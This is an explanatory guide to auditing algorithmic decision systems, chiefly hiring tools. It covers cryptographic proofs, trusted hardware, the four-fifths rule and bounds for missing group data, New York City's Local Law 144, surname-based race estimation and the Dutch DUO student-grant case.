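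Passing the test also shows only that the system matched the trusted copy during the test period. Gao and colleagues point out that the trusted copy can be the same interface on an earlier date. An auditor could therefore save a set of replies during the audit, and the buyer could repeat the test every month by comparing new replies with the saved ones.

### Fixing the logs in advance

Testing the interface today cannot show whether a log from last March is genuine, but a cryptographic commitment can show that nobody has changed the log since. On the day of the log, the employer adds a long random number to the file and runs the result through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The employer sends the auditor the string and keeps the file.

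The string, which is calculated from the log and a random number, reveals nothing about the log, and nobody can feasibly produce a different log that matches it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) calls these properties hiding and binding. At the audit, the employer hands over the log and the random number, and the auditor recalculates the string. If even one digit has changed, the strings won't match.

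Committing to a log costs the employer almost nothing, but the employer has to start before the period the audit covers, so it is too late to do this for the 1,000 applicants in the example. A commitment also can't show that the log was accurate in the first place.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With an ordinary commitment, the auditor eventually sees the file. A zero-knowledge proof avoids even that. It shows that a computation on hidden data gave a stated result, without revealing anything else about the data. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built an auditing system called ZkAudit on this idea:

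1. The developer publishes a commitment to each training record.
2. The developer trains the model and publishes a commitment to the finished weights, with a proof that training on those records produced them.
3. The auditor sends the developer something to compute, such as the gap between two groups' selection rates.
4. The developer computes it privately and publishes the answer, with a proof that the computation used the committed model and data.
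5. The auditor checks the proofs. In the tests of training proofs, each check took about 10 milliseconds.

The developer has to reveal the model's architecture, but not its weights or data.

To prove a computation, the system turns every step into equations. For example, to show that *b* is *a* divided by *c*, rounded down, the developer shows that $a = bc + r$ for some whole number *r* from 0 to $c-1$. A neural network needs a huge number of these equations, which the system encodes as polynomials. Two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points, so a check at a point chosen at random from a vast range will almost certainly expose a wrong computation.

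Producing the proofs is the expensive part. In one audit, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues checked how highly a film recommender ranked an item compared with others, using a random sample to keep the cost down. To estimate a share to within ε with probability 1 − δ, a sample of

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

is always enough. With δ at 10%, that means 600 items for an estimate within 5 percentage points, which cost $0.42, and 14,979 items for an estimate within 1 point, which cost $10.59. A check for demographic disparities in the training data of an image classifier cost $108. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, asked how the recommender would have behaved under different conditions, so the developer had to train it twice and prove both runs.

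Those models were small, but *FairZK* (2025) took 343 seconds to prove a fairness measure for a model with 47 million parameters, using the weights and summary information about the inputs instead of a particular dataset. For language models, proving time has fallen quickly. zkLLM (2024) took 30.2 picoseconds per parameter per token, while *Sable* (2026) takes 0.48 to 0.75 on a model with 32 billion parameters. At those rates, a proof for 1,000 tokens on a model of that size would take about 16 minutes with zkLLM and 15 to 24 seconds with *Sable*. Part of the improvement comes from a faster chip, and *Sable* doesn't yet hide the weights. Proving how a model was trained is still much harder than proving how it produced an answer, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

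Spot checks take even less computing time. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values in a calculation and then reveals a few for checking. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full zkLLM proof on Llama-2-7B took 388 seconds. However, the checker sees some of the weights and gets less certainty, because most of the calculation goes unchecked.

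Proofs can also show which version customers are using. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provider that publishes a commitment to its model and sends a proof with every answer. Customers can confirm that each answer came from that model without relying on statistics.

But a proof covers only the computation. For the hiring tool, it could show that version 4 produced an 8-point gap on the 800 committed rows, but not that the rows describe real applicants, that the groups on file are correct, or that the rejected applicants were unqualified. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues name manipulated data as one of their system's two major limitations. A proof on a known, fixed test set also doesn't show how the model performs on new cases, which is why Luck and colleagues require test data that are independent of the model. So the auditor still has to draw the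 sample and reconcile the totals.

### Trusted hardware

An auditor who is willing to trust a chip manufacturer can get similar assurance with less computation by using a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed area of a processor with encrypted memory that even the machine's owner can't read. The chip can sign a report of the code it has loaded. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, the report includes a number that the person checking has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

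In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used secure hardware to run tests when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer uploads an encrypted model and the auditor uploads encrypted tests, and neither sees the other's material. The hardware runs the tests and signs the score, along with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. Customers can later check that the model answering them has the same hash.

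Their prototype ran a compressed Llama model in a sealed environment on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same model cost $2.61 outside the sealed environment, and an uncompressed version cost $0.12 on a graphics chip. Sealing therefore roughly doubled the cost, while using ordinary processors instead of a graphics chip raised it about 22 times, even with the compressed model. Cai and colleagues used an Nvidia graphics chip with its own sealed mode and lost 3% of throughput with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% with one.

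The provider has to agree to use such hardware, and a flaw in the chip could expose both the model and the tests. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits if their evidence must hold up without trusting any hardware. For systems that make decisions continuously, it recommends proofs on a sample of those decisions. A yearly audit of 1,000 hiring decisions counts as occasional.

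### Pooling queries

Auditors can also avoid relying on the auditee's records by querying the system with cases of their own. One auditor rarely has enough realistic cases, and those who have them, such as hospitals and employers, usually can't share them. Biswas and colleagues propose that these organisations query the system separately and exchange only counts. Suppose that *n* auditors take part. If auditor *i* submits $A_i$ cases from group A and $B_i$ from group B, and the system approves $a_i$ and $b_i$ of them, the pooled gap is

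$$\frac{a_1+\dots+a_n}{A_1+\dots+A_n} - \frac{b_1+\dots+b_n}{B_1+\dots+B_n}$$

When auditors have different cases, averaging the gaps they each measure can give a very different answer from the one a single auditor with all the cases would calculate. Biswas and colleagues simulated 20 auditors checking whether a language model flagged comments about Christians and Muslims as toxic at different rates. The middle 90% of the auditors' separate estimates spanned 14 percentage points when their cases were similar and 181 points when their cases were very different. With very different cases, many estimates also showed the wrong group being flagged more often.

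Auditors who pool their counts can't check one another's. In the simulation, the true gap was 23 points, but two dishonest participants out of 22 could bring the estimate into the range that counted as fair. Biswas and colleagues therefore run the audit in rounds, with a fixed number of queries in each, and give less weight to participants whose counts don't fit their own earlier ones. With this defence, models with moderate or large gaps never passed as fair, even when 49% of participants were dishonest. Verdicts on models close to the limit were less reliable.

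Employers that use the same hiring tool could compare selection rates this way, as long as their combined applicants resemble the people the tool screens and the vendor treats these employers' queries like any others.

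## Comparing selection rates when some applicants' groups are unknown

An auditor can compare groups' selection rates without knowing which applicants were qualified, because the rates depend only on each applicant's group and whether the tool advanced them.

In the hiring example, the tool advanced 250 of the 500 applicants recorded as group A (50%) and 126 of the 300 recorded as group B (42%). A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so group B's is 0.42/0.50, or 0.84.

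### The four-fifths rule

American employers commonly compare the impact ratio with 0.8. This threshold comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, adopted with three other federal agencies in 1978. Under this "four-fifths rule", the agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure puts a group at a disadvantage. The hiring tool passes because its ratio is 0.84.

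The EEOC itself has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), and it is not the legal test for discrimination. That test comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out its three steps, none of which depends on a ratio of 0.8. The person complaining must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

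The ratio can also be misleading when selection rates are very high or very low. Suppose a tool advances 98% of one group and 80% of another. The ratio is 0.82, which passes, although the tool rejects applicants in the second group ten times as often. If it advances 2% of one group and 1% of the other, the ratio is 0.5, although the rates differ by only one percentage point. An auditor should report the selection rates as well as the ratio.

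How to interpret a ratio also depends on whether being selected is good or bad for the applicant. Gerchick and colleagues found two tools, a plagiarism detector and an image analyser, for which being selected was the worse outcome. For such tools, the group with the lowest ratio fares best.

### Passing the rule with a significant gap

The four-fifths rule alone does not account for sample size. If a tool advances 5 of 10 applicants from one group and 3 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.6, but advancing one more person from the second group would raise it to 0.8. With hundreds of applicants, a tool can pass the rule even when the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

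The usual check is a z-test. It asks how large the gap is compared with the gaps that chance would typically produce if the tool selected both groups at the same rate:

$$z = \frac{p_A - p_B}{\sqrt{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two selection rates, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of applicants, and $\bar{p}$ is the rate for both groups together (376 out of 800, or 47%). The result is about 2.2. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time, so the gap is statistically significant by the common 5% standard.

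The auditor can also put a 95% interval around the ratio:

$$\frac{p_B}{p_A} \times \exp\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-p_A}{n_A p_A}+\frac{1-p_B}{n_B p_B}}\right)$$

This gives a range of about 0.72 to 0.99. The tool passed the four-fifths rule for these 800 people, but if they are a sample of future applicants, the ratio for that larger population could well be below 0.8.

### Equal selection rates from a bad tool

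An impact ratio close to 1 doesn't show that a tool picks qualified people, because a tool that advanced applicants at random would also have a ratio close to 1.

An impact ratio of 1 doesn't show that the tool makes mistakes equally often in each group, either. Suppose 100 people apply from each group, 50 of them qualified, and the tool advances 50 from each. In group A it advances the 50 qualified people. In group B it picks at random and advances 25 qualified and 25 unqualified people. The impact ratio is 1, but the tool has rejected half the qualified applicants in group B and none in group A.

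A poor ratio does not prove that a selection practice is unfair, because the groups may differ in the share of applicants who have a qualification the job really needs. Title VII gives the employer a chance to defend the practice for this reason. To check whether such a difference explains the ratio, an auditor needs to know which applicants were qualified, but the employer can observe that only for some of them.

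### Adding the 200 applicants whose group is unknown

The ratio of 0.84 leaves out 200 people, a fifth of all applicants. Leaving them out doesn't distort the ratio if, within each group, the people who gave their group were as likely to advance as the people who didn't. An auditor usually can't check this, but can work out how much the ratio could change if they were included.

Gerchick and colleagues use a simple formula for this. If *x* people have no group on file, the selection rate for group B lies between

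$$\frac{B_{\text{advanced}}}{B_{\text{applied}} + x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{B_{\text{advanced}} + x}{B_{\text{applied}} + x}$$

In the example, this rate is between 126/500 (25.2%) and 326/500 (65.2%). Dividing by group A's rate of 50% gives a ratio between 0.50 and 1.30.

The formula assumes that all 200 people belong to group B, that the tool either rejected or advanced all of them, and that group A's rate stays at 50%. But the employer knows that the tool advanced 90 of the 200 and rejected 110. If all 200 belonged to group B, the group's rate would be 216/500, or 43.2%, and the ratio would be 0.86. The ratio would be the same if they all belonged to group A.

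The ratio changes much more if group membership among the unknown applicants is related to outcome. In the worst case for group B, all 110 unknown applicants who were rejected belong to group B and all 90 who advanced belong to group A. Group B's rate then falls to 126/410 while group A's rises to 340/590, and the ratio is 0.53. In the reverse case, group B's rate is 216/390 and group A's is 250/610, for a ratio of 1.35.

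| What the auditor supposes about the 200 | Group A's rate | Group B's rate | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 50.0% | 42.0% | 0.84 |
| All in B, all rejected (Gerchick and colleagues' lower limit) | 50.0% | 25.2% | 0.50 |
| All in B, all advanced (their upper limit) | 50.0% | 65.2% | 1.30 |
| The 110 rejected in B, the 90 advanced in A | 57.6% | 30.7% | 0.53 |
| The 90 advanced in B, the 110 rejected in A | 41.0% | 55.4% | 1.35 |
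| 125 in A and 75 in B, with all 75 rejected | 54.4% | 33.6% | 0.62 |
| 125 in A and 75 in B, with all 75 advanced | 42.4% | 53.6% | 1.26 |

The range from 0.53 to 1.35 is the one to report, because it covers every way of assigning the 200 people that fits the records. The formula's range starts too low, at ratios that don't fit the records, and ends too low, because it leaves out cases where group A's rate falls. At 1.35, group A is selected less often, with an impact ratio of 1/1.35, or 0.74. The tool could therefore be failing the four-fifths rule against either group.

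The last two rows of the table add the assumption that the 200 people divide between the groups in the same proportion as the 800. Even then the range is wide, because nobody knows how many of the 200 the tool rejected from each group.

An auditor can make the bounds more useful by working out how small a gap in selection rates among the applicants whose group is unknown would change the verdict. With 125 of these applicants in group A and 75 in group B, the ratio falls just below 0.8 if the tool advanced 65 from A (52%) and 25 from B (33%). That gap is wider than the one among the other 800 applicants, but not absurdly wide. A reader can judge whether such a gap is plausible more easily than whether every rejected applicant of unknown group belonged to group B.

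These bounds describe the 1,000 people who applied. A claim about future applicants is also subject to sampling error, and adding a 95% margin to each end widens the range to between 0.45 and 1.54. More applicants would reduce the sampling error, but they wouldn't narrow the bounds if a fifth of them still had no group on file. To narrow the bounds, the employer has to find out more people's groups, most obviously by asking them again. The employer could also estimate groups from names and addresses, but the estimates would contain errors.

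### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of hiring tools and relies on impact ratios. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must publish a summary of the audit with the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city that it uses such a tool. The auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

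For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the audit reports the share of each group scoring above the median for everyone in the data. Employers rarely use the median as their cut-off, so this figure can miss a large disparity. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, A and B, and 50 from each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, with 15 from group A and 5 from group B, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

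Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that employers don't have to take any specific action based on the audit results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. The guidance also makes the employer, not the vendor, responsible for having an audit, though a vendor may arrange one.

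Each audit must report how many people are in the "unknown category" but need not report how many of them the tool advanced. The public can therefore apply Gerchick and colleagues' formula to a published audit but can't calculate the sounder bounds. Gerchick and colleagues recommend requiring auditors to also publish the selection rate for people whose group is unknown, which would add one number per audit.

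The guidance forbids auditors to infer applicants' unknown groups. But if an employer doesn't collect group data, the auditor may use test data or other employers' records instead. An employer that never asks applicants for their race or sex can therefore be audited without any data from its own applicants. The department has set no standard for how much data is too little or for the quality of test data.

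### Pooled data from a vendor's customers

A vendor can have one audit done on records from many customers, and each customer can publish it. Under the department's guidance, an employer may rely on such an audit only if it gave the auditor its own records or is using the tool for the first time. The guidance sets no minimum for how many records an employer must contribute, and the employers whose records are combined don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job.

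Pooling data from several employers can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose an auditor combines the 800 applicants in the hiring example with 8,000 from other employers, 4,000 from each group, and the tool advanced exactly 50% of both groups at those other employers. The pooled selection rates are 50% and 49.4%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.99, although the ratio at the first employer is still 0.84.

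Pooling data from several employers can create a disparity that none of them has. Suppose one employer advances 60% of applicants from each group and receives 800 applications from group A and 200 from group B. Another advances 20% from each group and receives 200 applications from A and 800 from B. Each employer has an impact ratio of 1. The pooled rates are 52% for A and 28% for B, which gives a ratio of 0.54. An auditor with pooled data should calculate the rates for each employer separately before combining them.

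### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published under Local Law 144 and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, from July 2023 to early November 2024. Two of the six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group. The city kept no public collection, and some employers or auditors overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. Of the 25 reports they found for 2023, only 13 had a counterpart for 2024, although the law requires an audit every year.

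Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool, and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the other 9% used. In one audit that used test data, a random number generator produced scores for imaginary applicants. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Neither audit offers much evidence about how the tool treats real people.

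Readers also often couldn't tell how much of the historical data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to share some underlying analyses, with no mention of the overlap. Pooling could explain this, but the researchers couldn't establish the cause in every case. All the duplicates appeared in audits by one firm, DCI Consulting Group.

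Of the 116 audits, 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. Some may be due to chance, because an audit can cover up to 14 combinations of race and sex, and a few of those groups are often very small. There was also confusion over how to calculate the ratio, since 54% of the audits reported at least one above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate.

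Group data were missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and for well over half of applicants in several. For audits that disclosed how many people had missing data, Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much each ratio could change. If everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the people with missing data had the same mix of groups as everyone else, 28% could be.

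These percentages are not estimates of how many tools fail the four-fifths rule. To get the 70% figure, Gerchick and colleagues used the formula that ignores how many of the missing people the tool advanced. They applied it to each group in turn, although the same missing people can't all belong to every group. They call the assumption behind this figure unlikely and present the bounds as a demonstration. Research they reviewed on how employers collect group data suggested that the assumption behind the 28% figure is also unlikely to hold. Still, many of the published ratios above 0.8 can't establish that the tool passed for everyone it assessed.

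For small groups, the published ratio may be almost meaningless. If a tool advanced 5 of 10 people known to belong to a group, and another 200 people have no group on file, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 2% to 98% under the formula.

Vendors and auditors nevertheless drew broad conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features, although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when group data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit by that auditor in which a tool had failed.

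In interviews by Groves and colleagues, cited by Gerchick and colleagues, auditors described trouble getting the data they needed. They also worried that the law is ambiguous enough for an employer acting in bad faith to pick favourable data.

### Employers that publish nothing

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search 391 employers' websites as if they were looking for jobs. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool.

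An employer with no published audit may still be obeying the law. It may not use an automated tool, or it may have decided that its staff give the tool's score too little weight for the law to apply. It may also have posted the audit somewhere hard to find, or done the audit and chosen not to publish it. An outsider can't tell which of these explains the missing audit. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", since a researcher can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

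The published ratios are also a poor guide to the tools that employers use in general, because an employer with a low ratio has a motive to keep it private. Withholding an audit risks a fine of at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation lasting a year, while publishing a poor result could lead to a discrimination lawsuit that costs much more. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion over publishing may be one reason that nearly all the ratios in the audits they collected were above 0.8.

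The city did little to find out more. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the department responsible. They also found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed 32 companies whose published audits the department had already checked, finding only one problem.

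Timko and Schmidt describe the potential violations in more detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on DCI Consulting Group's blog. DCI sells these audits and is the firm whose audits contained the duplicates. The potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. The Comptroller also found that the law lets the department look for violations without waiting for a complaint, which contradicts Wright and colleagues' account of the department's powers.

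The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better reviews of bias audits and checks that employers repeat them each year. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. This is a serious gap, because applicants can't easily complain about a missing audit when they don't know whether the employer uses a tool.

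### Changes in 2026

New York City changed less in 2026 than the federal government did. The City Council's Local Law 25, *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), requires research into how automated employment tools affect employees.

The four-fifths rule is losing federal backing. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results without regard to the employer's likely intent, and so push employers to take race into account. The EEOC then scheduled the guidelines for withdrawal, projecting a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the proposed withdrawal to the White House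 for review.

Withdrawing the guidelines wouldn't repeal Title VII, and the National Law Review points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue over disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warns employers that the Justice Department's opinion doesn't free them to stop monitoring their hiring tools. Auditors in New York would still have to calculate the impact ratio, because the city's own rules define it.

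The changes to record-keeping could matter more to auditors. For decades, the EEOC has required larger private employers to report the race and sex of their workforce. It proposed ending that requirement in July 2026 (EEOC, 2026) and voted to do so in December, according to *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (Associated Press, 2026). Local Law 144 borrows its categories from the form used for those reports, so the city may need to define them itself. The EEOC's agenda also includes a proposal to end the separate duty to keep records that allow analysis of hiring procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. If employers then stop asking applicants for this information, the unknown category will grow and the bounds on every impact ratio will widen.

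## Looking for unequal treatment when no group data exist

Suppose the employer in the hiring example had never asked any of the 1,000 applicants for their group. The bounds that worked for 200 unknown applicants would be useless, because group B might consist entirely of people the tool rejected or entirely of people it advanced. The auditor can guess each applicant's group from their name and address, ask a statistics office that already has that information, or look for badly treated sets of applicants without using groups.

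### Guessing groups from surnames and addresses

American regulators and health researchers often estimate people's race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that US lenders generally can't require applicants for credit cards or car loans to state their race. Anyone checking those loans for discrimination therefore has to estimate it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in a case against Ally Bank, a car lender, that ended in a $98 million settlement.

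The auditor needs each person's surname, address and decision from the auditee, and census figures on which groups have which surnames and where each group lives. BISG assumes that within a group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a person with surname *s* in neighbourhood *g* belongs to group B:

$$P(B \mid s,g) = \frac{P(B \mid s)\,P(g \mid B)}{P(A \mid s)\,P(g \mid A) + P(B \mid s)\,P(g \mid B)}$$

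Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and the other 70% to group A. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 0.3% of everyone in group B and 0.1% of everyone in group A. Given both the surname and the address, the probability that the applicant belongs to group B is 0.30 × 0.003 divided by (0.70 × 0.001 + 0.30 × 0.003), or 56%, up from 30% based on the surname alone.

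The auditor must then turn these probabilities into selection rates. One way is to assign people to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off, and drop the rest. With a cut-off of 50%, this applicant counts as group B, and with 80%, the applicant is dropped. Chen and colleagues propose weighting people by their probabilities instead, so that this applicant counts as 0.56 of a person in group B and 0.44 of a person in group A.

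Random mistakes about people's groups would make the gap in approval rates look smaller than it is, but guessing groups from addresses can make it look larger, because an address is related to income as well as race, and income affects who gets a loan. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two neighbourhoods of 100 loan applicants each. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse. An auditor who knows only addresses and uses a 50% cut-off puts everyone in the rich neighbourhood in group A and everyone in the poor one in group B. If a lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, the true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B. The auditor calculates 100% and 0%, having counted all 30 group B applicants who got loans in group A.

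The table shows this lender and two others. Chen and colleagues invented the lenders in the top two rows, and the bottom row reverses one lender's preference between the groups. Gaps are group A's approval rate minus group B's, in percentage points.

| Whom the lender approves | True gap | Estimate with a 50% cut-off | Weighted estimate | Range the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the rich neighbourhood, nobody in the poor one | 40 | 100 | 40 | 40 only |
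| Rich: 70% of A, 80% of B. Poor: 20% of A, 30% of B | 10 | 46 | 18 | −14 to 94 |
| Rich: 80% of A, 70% of B. Poor: 30% of A, 20% of B | 30 | 54 | 22 | −6 to 86 |

Weighting gives the right answer when neighbours have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. Otherwise, in a large sample, the weighted approval rate for group *u* is wrong by

$$-\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{1}(A=u),\,Y \mid Z)]}{P(A=u)}$$

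where *Y* is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, *A* is the person's true group, and *Z* is whatever the auditor used to guess it. The covariance is positive if members of group *u* do better than other people with the same *Z*. So if a lender favours group A over its group B neighbours, as in the bottom row, weighting understates the gap. That is unfortunate, since this is the sort of discrimination an auditor most wants to catch.

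If the tool is fully automated, the auditor can in principle avoid this error by predicting people's groups from every input the tool uses, because people with the same inputs get the same decision whatever their group. But the auditor would need another dataset that records both those inputs and people's groups, which is hard to imagine for a tool that reads CVs.

Chen and colleagues also tested both estimates on about 17 million real mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had stated their race. Cut-offs exaggerated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% made the exaggeration worse and increased the share of applicants left unclassified from 6.5% to 63%. The public data contain no surnames, so the test guessed race from addresses alone. Full BISG would probably have been more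 accurate.

The last column of the table follows the approach in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019), which examines what an auditor can know from two unlinked datasets, one with decisions and the other with groups. The lender in the middle row approved 73 people in the rich neighbourhood. Only 30 people there belong to group B, so between 43 and 70 of the approvals went to group A. In the poor neighbourhood, group A received between 0 and 27 approvals. Group A's overall approval rate is therefore between 43% and 97%. Because the lender made 100 loans in all, group B's rate falls from 57% to 3% as group A's rises across that range.

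The range narrows when the shared information reveals either the group or the decision almost perfectly. In a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, county and income did neither, and every range that Kallus and colleagues calculated included a gap of zero. They had more success with an algorithm for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, because some genes predict both a patient's race and the right dose. Using those genes, they showed that the algorithm was less likely to recommend a high dose to Asian patients who needed one than to other patients who needed one. They still couldn't tell whether it did better for white patients or Black patients. An auditor who infers groups should publish the range instead of a single figure, which Kallus and colleagues call "fundamentally spurious".

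### Linking records at a statistics office

Some national statistics offices hold the missing group data. The auditee sends the office its records, with enough detail to identify each person. The office links these records to its population register, counts how many people from each group received each decision, and returns only the totals.

Statistics Netherlands did this for DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. Students who lived away from their parents got a larger grant, and from 2012 to 2023 DUO used a scoring formula to help decide whose address to check. The formula relied mainly on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home, and DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk. An 18-year-old on a basic vocational course who lived within a kilometre of their parents scored at least 120, while a 22-year-old university student who lived more than 50 kilometres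 away could score 12.

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, commissioned an audit from Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation, but neither had data on students' origins. DUO faced students with a migration background in 98% of the court cases over reclaimed grants, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. Until the official figures arrived, the evidence rested on surnames and assessments, according to the magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). In May 2024 Statistics Netherlands supplied group totals for five years between 2014 and 2022, which Algorithm Audit analysed in its *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen*.

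The formula was twice as likely to label students with a non-European background high risk as students of Dutch descent. Staff then picked students with a migration background for visits 6.2 times as often as the rest, Erasmus Magazine reports. Even among students the formula rated low risk, those of non-European descent got more visits. An audit of the formula alone would have missed most of the disparity.

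The government had already apologised for indirect discrimination that spring, after a report by the accountancy firm PwC. DUO had also replaced the risk profiles with random checks. The linked figures gave the first direct measure of the disparity. The government announced €61 million in compensation in 2024, and that November the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had broken the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. A state commission has since called for an end to this kind of profiling, as Cursor's *State Commission* reports.

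Linked totals cover only what the register records. Statistics Netherlands counted students as having a non-European background if they or a parent were born outside Europe, so students whose grandparents immigrated counted as Dutch. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* concludes that the system also discriminated by social and economic status, which these totals don't measure. The totals also don't show whether the students DUO flagged were more likely to have misused the grant. DUO had investigated only 3,179 of the students in the 2014 data, so it didn't know whether the others had misused it.

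To protect privacy, Statistics Netherlands rounds its totals to the nearest ten and withholds groups of fewer than ten people. This hardly matters for a national system, but it can change the result for a single employer. In the hiring example, rounding would turn the 126 people advanced from group B into 130 and raise the impact ratio from 0.84 to 0.87.

### Clustering cases by characteristics and treatment

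An auditor who cannot get group data can still look for kinds of people whom a system treats unusually badly. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tried this on DUO's records in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. Four of the seven authors work for Algorithm Audit, which publishes the software they used.

The software needs each person's characteristics and a measure of how the system treated them, such as whether it flagged them as high risk. It starts with everyone in one cluster and splits it in two, grouping people with similar characteristics. It then repeatedly splits the cluster where treatment varies most, until further splits would make the clusters too small. The auditor compares treatment across the clusters and looks at who is in the worst-treated one.

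For 2014, Holstege and colleagues left out students without a usable risk score and divided the remaining 214,599 into three clusters. They could then estimate each cluster's make-up from the totals Statistics Netherlands had supplied.

| Typical students in the cluster | Number | Flagged as high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |
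| Students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| University students, living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |

The 2019 data gave a similar pattern with two clusters. The software flagged the right students, but this was an easy test because it sorted them by the same three characteristics that DUO's formula mainly used. It largely reproduced a rule that anyone with the formula could have read. The software would be more useful for a complicated model whose rules nobody can read. The last column also came from linked data, and without that data the auditor would have known only that DUO flagged vocational students who lived near their parents.

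The difference between 50% and 3% is also not a gap between ethnic groups. If everyone in a cluster had the same chance of being flagged, the table would imply that DUO flagged about 28% of students with a non-European background and 18% of the others.

Clusters can also differ by chance. Holstege and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets in which the system treated every cluster alike on average. When they measured treatment on the same cases they had used to form the clusters, they found large differences. The differences disappeared when they used fresh cases. An auditor should therefore keep some cases out of the clustering and use them for testing, as Holstege and colleagues did with 20% of DUO's records.

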